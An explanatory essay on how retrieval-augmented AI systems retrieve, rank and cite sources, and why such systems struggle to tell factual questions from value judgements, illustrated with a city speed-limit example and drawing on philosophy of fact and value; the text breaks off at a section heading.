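# Handling value-laden and subjective questions in retrieval-augmented AI systems

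## How retrieval-augmented systems answer questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. The documents the system can search are its corpus. The retriever selects documents from the corpus, and the language model, called the generator, writes the answer from them. Researchers at Meta AI introduced the design in 2020. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) describes it as a combination of two memories: what the model absorbed during training and evidence it fetches on demand.

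Retrieval makes up for weaknesses in what a model learns from training. That knowledge is fixed once training ends and doesn't include a company's internal files or yesterday's news. The model also sometimes gives made-up answers, and it cannot cite the passage that supports a correct one. For these reasons, retrieval has become the default way to give a model knowledge it lacks, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has also changed web search results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagen, Mothe and colleagues), the report of a September 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a move from a list of links to a written text with references.

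The design suits questions that a document can settle, but many questions are not of this kind. Suppose a resident asks such a system, "Should our city lower its speed limit?" The system can look up part of the answer: the current limit, how many people are injured on the city's streets, and what happened to crashes and journey times in other cities that lowered their limits. But the answer also depends on how much a prevented injury should count against a small delay to a great many drivers, and on who should bear that delay. The corpus may well contain a columnist's view on this, or a policy that some council has adopted, but neither settles the matter for the resident the way a crash register settles the number of crashes.

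### From documents to passages

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way builders prepare documents before anyone asks a question. They convert web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text, and keep headings, dates and authorship as labels. They then split the text into passages, or "chunks", that overlap slightly to preserve context across the cuts. Tang and colleagues note that splitting text into fixed lengths is fast and predictable but breaks it off mid-thought. A traffic study might give its crash figures in one passage and the caveats about them in the next, and the retriever can return one without the other.

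The builders then index the passages in two ways. A keyword index matches words exactly, which works well for street names and ordinance numbers. The other index holds embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds every passage once, in advance. When a question *q* arrives, it embeds that too, and scores each passage *p* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

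sim(*q*, *p*) = E₁(*q*)E₁(*p*) + E₂(*q*)E₂(*p*) + … + Eₙ(*q*)Eₙ(*p*)

Embedding search gives each passage a score, and a higher score means a closer match. It can match a passage about "slow zones" to a question about a lower speed limit even though the two have no words in common. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. Tang and colleagues call this hybrid search a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

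Some systems also rework the question before searching. One method has a language model draft a hypothetical answer and searches with that draft, on the theory that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. Tang and colleagues point out that the retriever may match this generated text whether or not the corpus supports it. For the speed-limit question, a draft that leans towards yes will also tend to find passages that favour yes.

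Similarity measures what a passage is about, but not what kind of passage it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online seller who asks about shipping rates for small parcels. A retriever that works by similarity cannot distinguish the official rate schedule from another seller's complaint about rate increases. It also cannot reliably distinguish opposite opinions, since people who disagree about something tend to use the same vocabulary. For example, columns for and against a lower limit may be close together in the index.

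### Choosing which passages count

The first search retrieves many candidate passages. A second, slower step called reranking puts them in a better order, often by having a language model compare each one with the question. The system passes only the top few to the generator, the model that writes the answer, because models use very long inputs poorly and every extra passage adds delay and expense. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline with this typical structure, which stored the twenty best passages per query for later analysis and gave the generator five. The resident's answer would then rest on five excerpts, however large the corpus.

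Builders who worry about unreliable material can add a source filter, which is any rule that admits, excludes or ranks documents according to a judgement of how reliable their source is. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested about the simplest one possible. They gave each type of source *s* a reliability weight λ(*s*) and multiplied it by the similarity score of the document *d*:

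score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

If a forum post has a similarity of 0.9 and forums have a weight of 0.5, the post's score is their product, 0.45. It ranks below a government report with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.54. On a corpus of 120 health documents, this method raised Precision@5, the share of good hits among the top five results, from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain is large, but the test was small and the weak sources could be identified from the documents' labels.

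*AuthorityBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares filters that rank documents by relevance, usefulness or the authority of the source, and the authority filter improved the accuracy of answers the most. That filter scores the source without using the question, so it would treat a document the same way whether the resident asked what the speed limit is or what it ought to be.

Commercial products offer cruder versions. OpenAI's web search tool has no site filter by default, but developers can limit it to a list of up to 100 websites. Anthropic lets developers list either the sites to allow or the sites to block.

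### Grounded, faithful and still poor

The system then places the chosen passages in the generator's input along with the question and some instructions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave the four models they tested strict instructions to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The models gave that reply to between 15% and 52% of the questions.

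An answer is grounded when the passages given to the model support the claims in it. Fetching documents does not guarantee this, because they can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or badly ranked, as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes. "Faithful" usually means nearly the same thing. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts an answer as faithful if it stays within what the context supports.

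*WinSyn* (2026) contains a working test. A language model breaks the answer into separate claims, looks for support for each in the retrieved passages, and marks it as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is

(supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) ÷ all claims

so that an answer with seven supported claims, two partially supported and one unsupported gets 0.8. The instructions state plainly that this measures grounding in the evidence and not factual correctness. If the passages are wrong, a perfectly faithful answer repeats their mistakes. One further instruction matters for questions like the resident's. The judging model is to count common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported. "Safety has to come first" sounds like a truism of just that kind and could pass on those grounds, yet in an answer about speed limits it may be carrying the entire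 recommendation.

"Faithful" has a second, stricter sense when applied to citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and influenced the model in making it. A model may instead draw the answer from its training and then cite a passage that seems to fit.

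Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model's citations show where its answers came from. They took four words from a sentence the model had written, pasted them into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one run, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. Their baseline model switched its citation to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set drawn from the wider web. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported figures of up to 57% for a much larger model, but without the control that Khan and Bhuyan added. Khan and Bhuyan's model is small by current standards, so the exact rates may not hold for other models, but the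 experiment does show that a citation is weak evidence of where a sentence came from.

Faithfulness tests check only what an answer contains, so an answer with accurate citations and no unsupported claims can still be bad. *MAM-AI* states that leaving something out, or refusing to answer, does not count as unfaithful. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured the effect of this using Formula 1 timing data, chosen because it allows a complete list of the facts relevant to each race decision. The study scored both precision, the share of an answer's claims that the data support, and coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. When six leading models answered in Portuguese, precision ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, while coverage ranged from 0.46 to 0.84. The model with the highest precision, grok-4.3, had the lowest coverage, and the model with the lowest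 precision had the highest coverage. The pattern changes with language (in English, grok-4.3 covered 0.84 of the facts), and this is one preprint by one author. But precision ignores omissions by definition, so a model that made a single supported claim would get full marks.

Nobody can neutrally list everything that matters in setting a speed limit, as someone could for a motor race, because whoever writes the list has to judge what is important. They have to decide, for example, whether to include traffic noise, delivery drivers' earnings, or whether parents feel able to let their children cycle to school.

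Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a system asked which leadership qualities matter most for the head of a startup. It might write about decisiveness, assertiveness and competitive drive but leave out empathy and inclusiveness. They argue that such an answer could do very well on the standard measures of relevance and faithfulness. They report no scores for it, so the example illustrates a kind of omission these measures can fail to detect, but not how often this happens.

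### What the benchmarks reward

Evaluation datasets influence which abilities developers improve. Agrawal and colleagues, who also propose an opinion-aware system, audited 36 major evaluation datasets from 2013 to 2025. Among these, OpinioRAG tests whether a system can synthesise opinions, and PIR and BERDS test whether a retriever finds different perspectives on an issue. Agrawal and colleagues read the rest as built on the assumption that each question has a definitive answer, and as rewarding systems for converging on it. One of these, RAGuard, even treats Reddit discussions as misinformation that a system should resist.

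The count has three caveats. The full table marks TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as partly concerned with opinion, although the text groups it with the rest. Several of the 36 datasets, such as the school-science questions of ARC, test language models in general more than retrieval. The researchers who conducted the audit also have an alternative to promote. These caveats do not change the overall finding much. Tang and colleagues, who have no stake in the matter of opinions, found that researchers evaluate the newest retrieval systems almost exclusively on six datasets: HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The audit marks all six "No" in the column for opinion, so a system could lead all six rankings without ever having faced a question like the resident's.

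### Where values can enter

The newest systems are "agentic", meaning the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. For example, OpenAI's *Web search* guide suggests a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, since it can refine its searches as it reads the results. This gives the model more control over which passages it retrieves, but none over what the corpus contains. Tang and colleagues observe that an agent chooses whether and what to retrieve, "but never what exists to be retrieved".

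Values can therefore enter an answer through the choice of corpus, the choice of passages and the writing. Whoever assembles the corpus determines whether the system can answer the resident's question using submissions from bus drivers and bereaved families, or only engineering reports. The retriever, the reranker and any source filter then pick the few passages the generator receives, by rules that somebody wrote or trained for other purposes. If the resident wants a yes or a no and the five passages contain only crash rates and journey times, the generator has to weigh one against the other when it writes the answer, on a basis the passages don't provide.

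## Telling factual questions from questions of judgement

A system can only treat the resident's question differently from a request for crash figures if something in it can tell the two apart. The difference lies in what the answer depends on. The answer to a factual question depends only on how things are, whether or not anyone has found out yet. The answer to a judgement question also depends on what somebody values, prefers or requires. Questions about a single speed limit can fall on either side of that line in several ways:

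| Kind of question | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What is the speed limit on Mill Road? | Looking it up |
| Disputed or unknown fact | Did the lower limit in the next city cause its fall in injuries? | Better evidence than anyone has so far |
| Prediction | How many fewer people will be hurt here over five years if the limit drops? | Lowering the limit and comparing the outcome with similar cities |
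| Factual question about values | What do residents think of a lower limit? | A good survey |
| Matter of taste | Is a slow drive through town more pleasant? | Only the preference of whoever is driving |
| Evaluation | Is the present limit a good policy? | The facts, plus a standard for what makes a policy good |
| Recommendation | Should our city lower the limit? | The facts, a standard, and a comparison with the other things the city could do |

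The last three rows are judgement questions and the others are factual. An evaluation does not imply a particular recommendation, since somebody may think the present limit is poor and still want the council to spend its money on pedestrian crossings instead. The survey question is easy to confuse with the recommendation. If 70% of residents favour a lower limit, that is a fact about residents, and it answers the "should" question only for someone who also makes the value judgement that the city ought to do what most residents want.

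Whether people agree on an answer doesn't determine whether a question is one of fact or value. Historians still argue about where the hot dog comes from, with Frankfurt and Vienna both claiming it, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Almost everyone would agree that a child's life matters more than a minute of a driver's time, but that is still a value judgement. This matters in practice because machines can detect disagreement between documents fairly easily, so builders may be tempted to use it to tell the two kinds of question apart.

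Wording is also a poor guide. "Which bus should I take to reach the station by nine?" contains "should", but it is a factual question because the passenger has supplied the goal and it can be answered from a timetable. "Is Mill Road safe?" sounds like a request for information, but it is value-laden because someone must decide how many injuries are acceptable before the road can be called safe.

### Words that describe and judge at once

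Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "generous" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts them with thin terms such as "good", "bad" and "ought", which evaluate but describe very little. Any sort of act can be bad, but only one in which somebody puts themselves ahead of others can be selfish.

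Thick terms, such as "cruel", both describe and evaluate, which challenges the distinction between factual questions and questions of judgement. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty caused a revolt is both explaining the revolt and condemning the king. If nobody can separate the description from the condemnation, then "Was the king cruel?" doesn't fit properly into either category.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used such words in a 2002 book attacking the fact/value dichotomy. One of his targets, Rudolf Carnap, had divided factual language into terms for what people observe and terms that belong to a theory. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises Putnam's objection that "cruel" fits neither group. An onlooker who sees a man beating a child doesn't see the cruelty as a separate thing, and can call the man cruel without committing to a theory that all cruel people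 share some brain state.

John McDowell had earlier given a more general argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no neutral description picks out the same cases as a word like "lewd". If "lewd" were a neutral description with disapproval added, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could still learn the neutral part and predict which new cases insiders would call lewd. McDowell thinks the outsider could not do this.

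Philippa Foot challenged the distinction between factual and evaluative claims by trying to derive a verdict from a plain description. She argued that a remark is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, so it would be inconsistent to accept that description and deny the rudeness. The usual reply is to apply the same argument to a word whose values one rejects. Someone can consistently agree that a dance is an overt sexual display, decline to call it lewd, and see nothing bad in it, so the description alone doesn't imply the condemnation. This reply isn't quite decisive, because Foot could say that the dance is lewd whether or not the person calls it that, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to use the word.

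Even if Putnam is right, his argument undermines less of the fact-value distinction than the word "collapse" suggests. According to *The Last Collapse?* (2022), an essay review of his book, Putnam objects to an inflated dichotomy between descriptive and evaluative sentences rather than to the weaker claim that they differ. Dall'Agnol accepts many of Putnam's criticisms and still finds reasons to distinguish facts from values. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, doubts that thick terms are the reason the distinction fails, and his doubt is useful evidence because he thinks it does fail, on other grounds.

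McDowell's argument concerns a neutral description that would match a thick word in every case, including cases nobody has met yet. A system that answers questions can also take a more practical approach, because it only has to answer one question about one case. If asked whether a prison guard was cruel, it can report what he did, whether he knew that it hurt, and what reason he gave, and then mark the step from there to "cruel" as a judgement. Even if the word "safe" can't be split into description and judgement, the question "Is Mill Road safe?" can be split into how many people are hurt there each year, how that compares with similar streets, and how many injuries are acceptable. The list of parts isn't perfectly neutral, since somebody chose to count injuries and leave out near misses. But a reader who sees the parts can object to that choice, which is hard to do with a bare "yes, it's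 safe".

### How much evidence is enough

The argument from inductive risk applies even to questions with no loaded words in them. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more confidence before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before they accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Because the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

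Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied with the standard rule for acting under uncertainty, which is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the act with the highest total. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis gains *b* if it is true and costs *c* if it is false, that doing nothing gains and costs nothing, and that the hypothesis has probability *p*. Acting is then worthwhile when

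*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, any probability of success above one half is enough. If the harm would be nineteen times as great as the good, the probability has to exceed 0.95.

So far this agrees with Rudner. But Jeffrey points out that *b* and *c* belong to a particular act, and the same hypothesis can serve many acts. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. There is no single threshold at which a scientist should accept the hypothesis. Jeffrey therefore wants scientists to state its probability and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that settling on a probability *p* already meant accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is *p*.

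Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more concrete reason why reporting a probability doesn't keep values out. Scientists make choices that risk error long before they reach a conclusion, and those choices can't be seen in the resulting data. Her main case is a Dow Chemical study in which toxicologists fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of their livers. Pathologists evaluated the same slides from the female rats three times. Among rats given 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, they found tumours in 20 of 50 in 1978, 27 of 50 in a 1980 review commissioned by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and 9 of 50 in a 1990 review commissioned by the paper industry. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they decided by majority vote.

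If a pathologist counts every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin may look more dangerous than it is, and industry will bear the cost of stricter rules. Counting none of them may make it look safer than it is and leave the public at risk. Douglas argues that pathologists have to weigh these errors against each other because the slides alone can't determine how to classify borderline cases. Hiding the dose from them would help only partly, since livers from the two higher-dose groups also showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

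The same case shows that whether a question is value-laden can depend on a disputed fact. Some toxicologists think that dioxin has a threshold below which it causes no cancer. If they are right, which doses carry no cancer risk is a purely biological question. Others think dioxin may work like radiation, where any dose carries some small chance of cancer. If so, "Is this dose safe?" has no answer until someone says how much risk is acceptable.

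Factual questions remain distinct from questions of judgement despite inductive risk. Douglas agrees that values have no direct bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis. Neither the paper industry nor the regulator can decide whether a rat had a tumour. Values bear on when to stop collecting evidence and give a firm answer, a choice that a retrieval system's generator makes whenever it summarises retrieved passages. Writing "Lower limits reduce injuries" means accepting a hypothesis on the reader's behalf. Writing "Two of the three studies found fewer injuries, and the third found no change" follows Jeffrey's advice and lets the reader decide how much evidence is enough. The second seems the better default when the reader has a decision to make, even though it still depends on how the three research teams classified borderline cases.

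### Sorting questions before retrieval

Many retrieval systems already sort questions before they search, a step engineers call routing. Tang and colleagues find three purposes for it: deciding whether to retrieve, how much to retrieve, and which model should answer. They do not list identifying questions whose answers depend on values.

Individual systems follow this pattern. Adaptive-RAG, one of the routers that Tang and colleagues review, trains a classifier to separate trivial questions, questions that need one search, and questions that need several. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) has a language model choose between four labels. "Obvious" questions skip retrieval, "small" ones get a search and a cheap model, "large" ones draw on several sources, and "reasoning" questions go to the strongest model available. *R²Adapter* (2026) has the model output only 0 for a fact-based query or 1 for a reasoning-based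 one. *FAIR-RAG* and *R²Adapter* would presumably both classify the resident's question as reasoning. It would then get more effort and perhaps a better model, but no warning that the answer depends on values.

Benchmarks for questions that a system should decline have the same gap. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, define six kinds of unanswerable request: underspecified, based on a false presupposition, nonsensical, in a format the system can't handle, unsafe, and outside the database. None of these covers a question about what is fair or worthwhile. The nearest is the underspecified request, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no mention of where. For these, Peng and colleagues accept a refusal, a request for clarification, or a balanced reply that considers several perspectives. The last two would suit the resident quite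 well, but "underspecified" doesn't quite describe the resident's question. It lacks a standard of value, which the resident may not have settled on, rather than a detail the resident forgot to mention, such as the name of a building.

Some routing methods could make matters worse. Tang and colleagues describe one that prompts the model to say whether it can answer without retrieval, and retrieves only if it can't, but they warn that models are poor at estimating what they can answer correctly. Another method, Rowen, poses the question in several phrasings and languages and to other models, then treats agreement among the answers as a sign that retrieval is unnecessary. This is reasonable for a factual question such as the date of a battle, but on a judgement question the models might agree because they share a leaning, and the system would then skip a search that could have found other views.

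A builder could add a route for judgement questions. The method that needs the least computation is to compare the question's embedding with those of stored examples, which avoids calling a language model. Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* describes a shopping assistant with three such routers, each right about 85–90% of the time on the organisation's own test set. They identify what the user wants, which type of product it concerns, and whether a prepared answer exists. That accuracy would not necessarily carry over to separating judgement questions from factual ones. The three routers distinguish questions by topic and purpose, and embeddings capture topic well, but "What is the speed limit on Mill Road?" and "What should the speed limit on Mill Road be?" have the same topic and nearly the same words.

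A language model can label questions as subjective. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), which studies how the phrasing of queries affects models, includes a prompt for this. The label covers queries that invite taste or value judgement without giving criteria, have no objective rubric for a correct answer, and depend on preferences more than evidence. "Should I learn Rust or Go?" is subjective, but a question about the iPhone 13's battery capacity isn't.

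The condition "without criteria" is the best part of this test. If the resident asked, "Should we lower the limit, if all we care about is fewer injuries?", the question would include its own criterion, and answering it would only require a prediction. But the prompt also lists "best", "beautiful", "should" and "worth" as typical signs, and a model that relied on them might miss "Is Mill Road safe?". The test also returns only true or false, so a question about the best smartphone gets the same label as one about whether to lower a speed limit. The system could ask the phone buyer what they like, but a speed limit also affects people who aren't in the conversation.

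All routers that run before retrieval have the weakness of choosing a path without any retrieved evidence. Tang and colleagues add that a router cannot detect its own mistakes. A wrong choice still produces an answer, but a weaker one, and nothing shows where the loss occurred. To find out, the system would have to run the path it didn't take.

### Sorting by how the passages disagree

The alternative is to retrieve first and then look at how the passages relate to each other. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, built a benchmark for this. They took 458 queries from existing datasets, among them one on fast-changing facts, one on questions that depend on time or place, and one of contested yes-or-no questions. Each came with an average of 9.2 results from Google Search. Two annotators with linguistic training independently judged how the results conflicted,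 if they did, and resolved their differences by discussion, after which a third expert reviewed the label. Each category has its own expected style of answer:

| Relation between the passages | Example query | Expected answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer with no added doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
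| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The most recent information | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source | 5 |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the passages at once. For example, a passage saying that buses are faster where they have their own lanes complements one saying that cars are faster elsewhere, because a person can accept both. Passages saying that humans are fundamentally good and that they are fundamentally evil conflict, because no one could reasonably agree with both.

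Models often chose the wrong category, even when given the query, the passages and the definitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models, was right 65.3% of the time, and the weakest was right 53.1% of the time. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

Cattan and colleagues then had models write answers, and used another language model to judge whether each answer followed the expected style. This judge agreed with human raters on 89 of 100 test cases. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons before it answers, wrote factual sentences that had support in the passages 96.2% of the time, but it answered only 36.2% of the queries with conflicting opinions or findings in the expected style. On every other category it managed at least 74%. In a sample of the failures, Cattan and colleagues found that models faced with conflicting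 opinions had either presented one viewpoint or presented several with a strong bias towards one, which a grounding score would not have detected.

The failure can largely be corrected. When the same model had to name the type of conflict before writing its answer, its score on conflicting opinions rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. When the researchers gave it the correct type, it reached 87.9%. So the model could summarize a dispute fairly, but usually didn't unless prompted to notice the dispute. Cattan and colleagues ran these tests on models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well score higher without this help.

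These categories, however, have a serious limitation as a way to tell fact from value. "Conflicting opinions or research outcomes" includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and both get a neutral summary of viewpoints. That suits the first question, but a reader asking the second needs to know which trials were larger and better run, which a neutral summary could leave out. Cattan and colleagues weren't trying to separate the two kinds of question, but a builder who used their scheme to detect value questions would be treating disagreement as the sign of a value judgement.

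The opposite mistake could do more damage. Suppose the resident's system retrieves five passages that all favour a lower limit. The passages don't conflict, and the expected answer for "no conflict" is clear and introduces no alternative viewpoints. A system that followed the scheme correctly would therefore tell the resident that the city should lower its limit.

A system can read the question to judge whether the answer depends on values, and compare the retrieved passages to see whether the sources disagree. If the answer depends on values but the passages all agree, the system has reason to search again for the other side. It has reason to weigh the evidence rather than list opinions when the passages disagree on a question that doesn't depend on values.

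*RAG-Check* (2025) makes the distinction even later, after the system has answered. It evaluates systems that answer questions about images, and splits each answer into statements. An algorithm then labels each statement objective or subjective, and the subjective ones get no score because they are debatable. This avoids marking a matter of taste as true or false. But if the same rule were applied to an answer about speed limits, the sentence containing the recommendation would not be checked.

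### How common judgement questions are

If few people asked judgement questions, builders could reasonably ignore all this. The largest relevant count comes from Anthropic. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with its Claude assistant in one week of February 2025. A smaller Claude model rated how much subjective judgement each one required of the assistant, on a scale of four levels:

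- At level 1, the answer is the same for everyone, as with "What's the capital of France?"
- Level 2 covers established knowledge that needs some choice in the explaining, such as how photosynthesis works.
- Level 3 depends on personal circumstances, as in planning a two-week trip to Italy.
- Level 4 depends entirely on preferences or values, as in "Should I become a vegetarian?"

The model placed 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%, at level 3 or 4. The share was 42.8% in a further sample of 1.5 million conversations and 43.1% in one limited to a newer model.

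Huang and colleagues note that many of the subjective conversations in the 44% involve few or no values, such as software discussions that come down to technical preference. "What's the best way to scale our database?" is at level 3. The figure is also a share of whole conversations with a general assistant, not of individual questions, and those conversations may include requests to write or edit something. A hospital's document search or a legal database could have a very different mix. Even a much smaller share would make judgement questions far too common to treat as exceptions.

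In the study's subjective conversations, users stated no values of their own in 54.9% of cases, while the assistant's replies showed none in only 1.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted values implied by the assistant's choices but counted users' values only if they were stated outright. The assistant's most frequent "values" were also bland ones, such as helpfulness and professionalism. Still, the results suggest that people often ask for a judgement without saying what they care about, and get an answer based on values they didn't state.

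It is harder to say how reliably anyone can do this sorting. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and found that the Claude filter had put 97.8% of them on the correct side of the divide between levels 2 and 3. That is far higher than the 65.3% in the study by Cattan and colleagues, but the task was also much easier, with two options instead of five and no web pages to compare. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another. Their divide also differs somewhat from the one that matters here, since it counts both an Italian itinerary and a decision about vegetarianism as subjective.

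*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) measures how accurately models fact-check claims phrased as fact and claims phrased as opinion. It does not test whether models can tell the two apart. All three models for which it gives figures did worse on claims phrased as fact. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 64.8% of those and on 78.8% of claims phrased as opinion. These results don't support routing factual questions down an "easy" path because facts seem simple.

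### What a wrong label costs

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose 44% of questions are subjective and the classifier labels 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it would treat 44 subjective questions as factual and 56 factual questions as subjective.

When a system treats a fact as a matter of opinion, it creates needless doubt. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a query about how many people have visited the International Space Station. One answer reported 258 people, then added that other sources put the figure above 260, as though the number were disputed, when one of the sources was out of date. In their error analysis, they found that models often hedge in this way when the passages don't conflict or differ only in age. The harm is small here, but it would be larger if someone asked whether a medicine interacts with alcohol and was told that views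 differ.

Treating an opinion as fact does a different kind of harm, because the reader doesn't find out that anyone made a judgement. In *FAIR-RAG*'s scheme, a judgement question labelled "obvious" would go straight to the model without a search. The resident might get a confident yes based on the model's training, with no passage to check it against. A later section covers how often this happens in answers about the news.

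Reducing one error tends to increase the other. When Cattan and colleagues made Gemini name the type of conflict before answering, its score rose 37 points on queries with conflicting opinions and fell almost 4 on queries with no conflict. When Gemini had to name the type and answer in a single step, the drop on queries with no conflict was more than 7 points. The gain outweighs the loss on their benchmark, which they deliberately filled with queries likely to cause conflict. On a system that mostly gets plain factual questions, the small loss would occur much more often than the large gain.

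Rudner's argument applies to the classifier itself, then. Let *p* be the probability that a question turns on values, *u* the cost of treating a factual question as one of judgement, and *v* the cost of treating a judgement question as factual. If correct labels cost nothing, a system should use the judgement route when

*p* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × *u*, which is the same as *p* > *u* ÷ (*u* + *v*)

A builder who thinks presenting opinion as fact is three times worse than needless hedging should use the judgement route whenever *p* exceeds 0.25. For a medical service where needless hedging is three times worse, the threshold would be 0.75. No dataset contains *u* and *v*, so somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats them as equally bad.

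A system can reduce the harm from a wrong label by labelling each part of a question separately. Tang and colleagues describe methods that break a complex query into simpler ones before searching, although builders use them for factual questions that take several steps. The resident's question would become four: how many people are hurt on the city's streets now, what happened in cities that lowered their limits, what residents think, and how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury. Only the last calls for a value judgement. If the router mislabels it, the resident still has the answers to the other three.

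## Why filtering for reliable sources does not supply values

The system can answer most of the resident's question from documents, but not how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury. A builder might hope to settle that too by having the system read only careful, accurate sources and adopt their conclusions about the speed limit.

The argument against this has four premises and a conclusion:

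1. A source filter selects for accuracy.
2. Accuracy is a record on factual claims that somebody can check.
3. Factual claims alone do not entail a substantive recommendation, meaning one that chooses between options the facts leave open.
4. Where the admitted sources do contain value judgements, their factual record gives no sufficient reason to prefer one judgement to another.
5. Therefore, a source filter does not by itself answer a judgement question.

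The passages that pass a filter contain either only facts or both facts and judgements. No recommendation follows from facts alone (premise 3), and an author's accuracy doesn't show that their judgements are good (premise 4).

### The speed limit in numbers

Suppose that lowering the limit would prevent 2 deaths a year and cost travellers 400,000 hours a year. These are invented figures, as are all the others in this example. Let *v* be the number of hours of travel that one prevented death is worth. If nothing else counts, the change is worth making when

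2 × *v* > 400,000, which is the same as *v* > 200,000

Retrieval can supply estimates of the deaths and the hours, and a source filter can improve those estimates. An engineer who doubts that the change would prevent 2 deaths can study more crashes, but no count of crashes or hours would reveal a mistake in *v*.

Calculating *v* from the hours of life lost in a death still requires value judgments. Someone who dies with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours, which is more than 200,000, so by this calculation the city should lower the limit. The calculation treats an hour of lost life as equal to an hour of slower driving, and it counts the death of an 80-year-old for much less than the death of a child. It also assumes that small delays add up. If 100,000 people share the 400,000 hours, each of them loses 4 hours a year, or about 40 seconds a day. Some people think that no number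 of 40-second delays could outweigh a death. Others reply that everybody who drives already accepts some risk of death to save time.

The system could also look up an official rate, since transport ministries in many countries publish money values for a prevented death and for an hour of travel time. If a ministry valued a prevented death at 4 million and an hour at 10, *v* would be 400,000 and the city should lower the limit. If it valued an hour at 25, *v* would be 160,000 and the city should keep the current limit. The system can report either rate accurately, but if it uses one to recommend a limit, it adopts the ministry's judgement.

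Economists often derive such values from what people pay, or say they would pay, for a small reduction in risk. Whether a city should weigh deaths this way is a value judgment that facts about payment cannot settle, and some residents would object that the method reflects how much money people have. A council may still have good reason to use the official rate, such as a legal requirement. A later section covers collections with that kind of authority.

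### What a credibility rating measures

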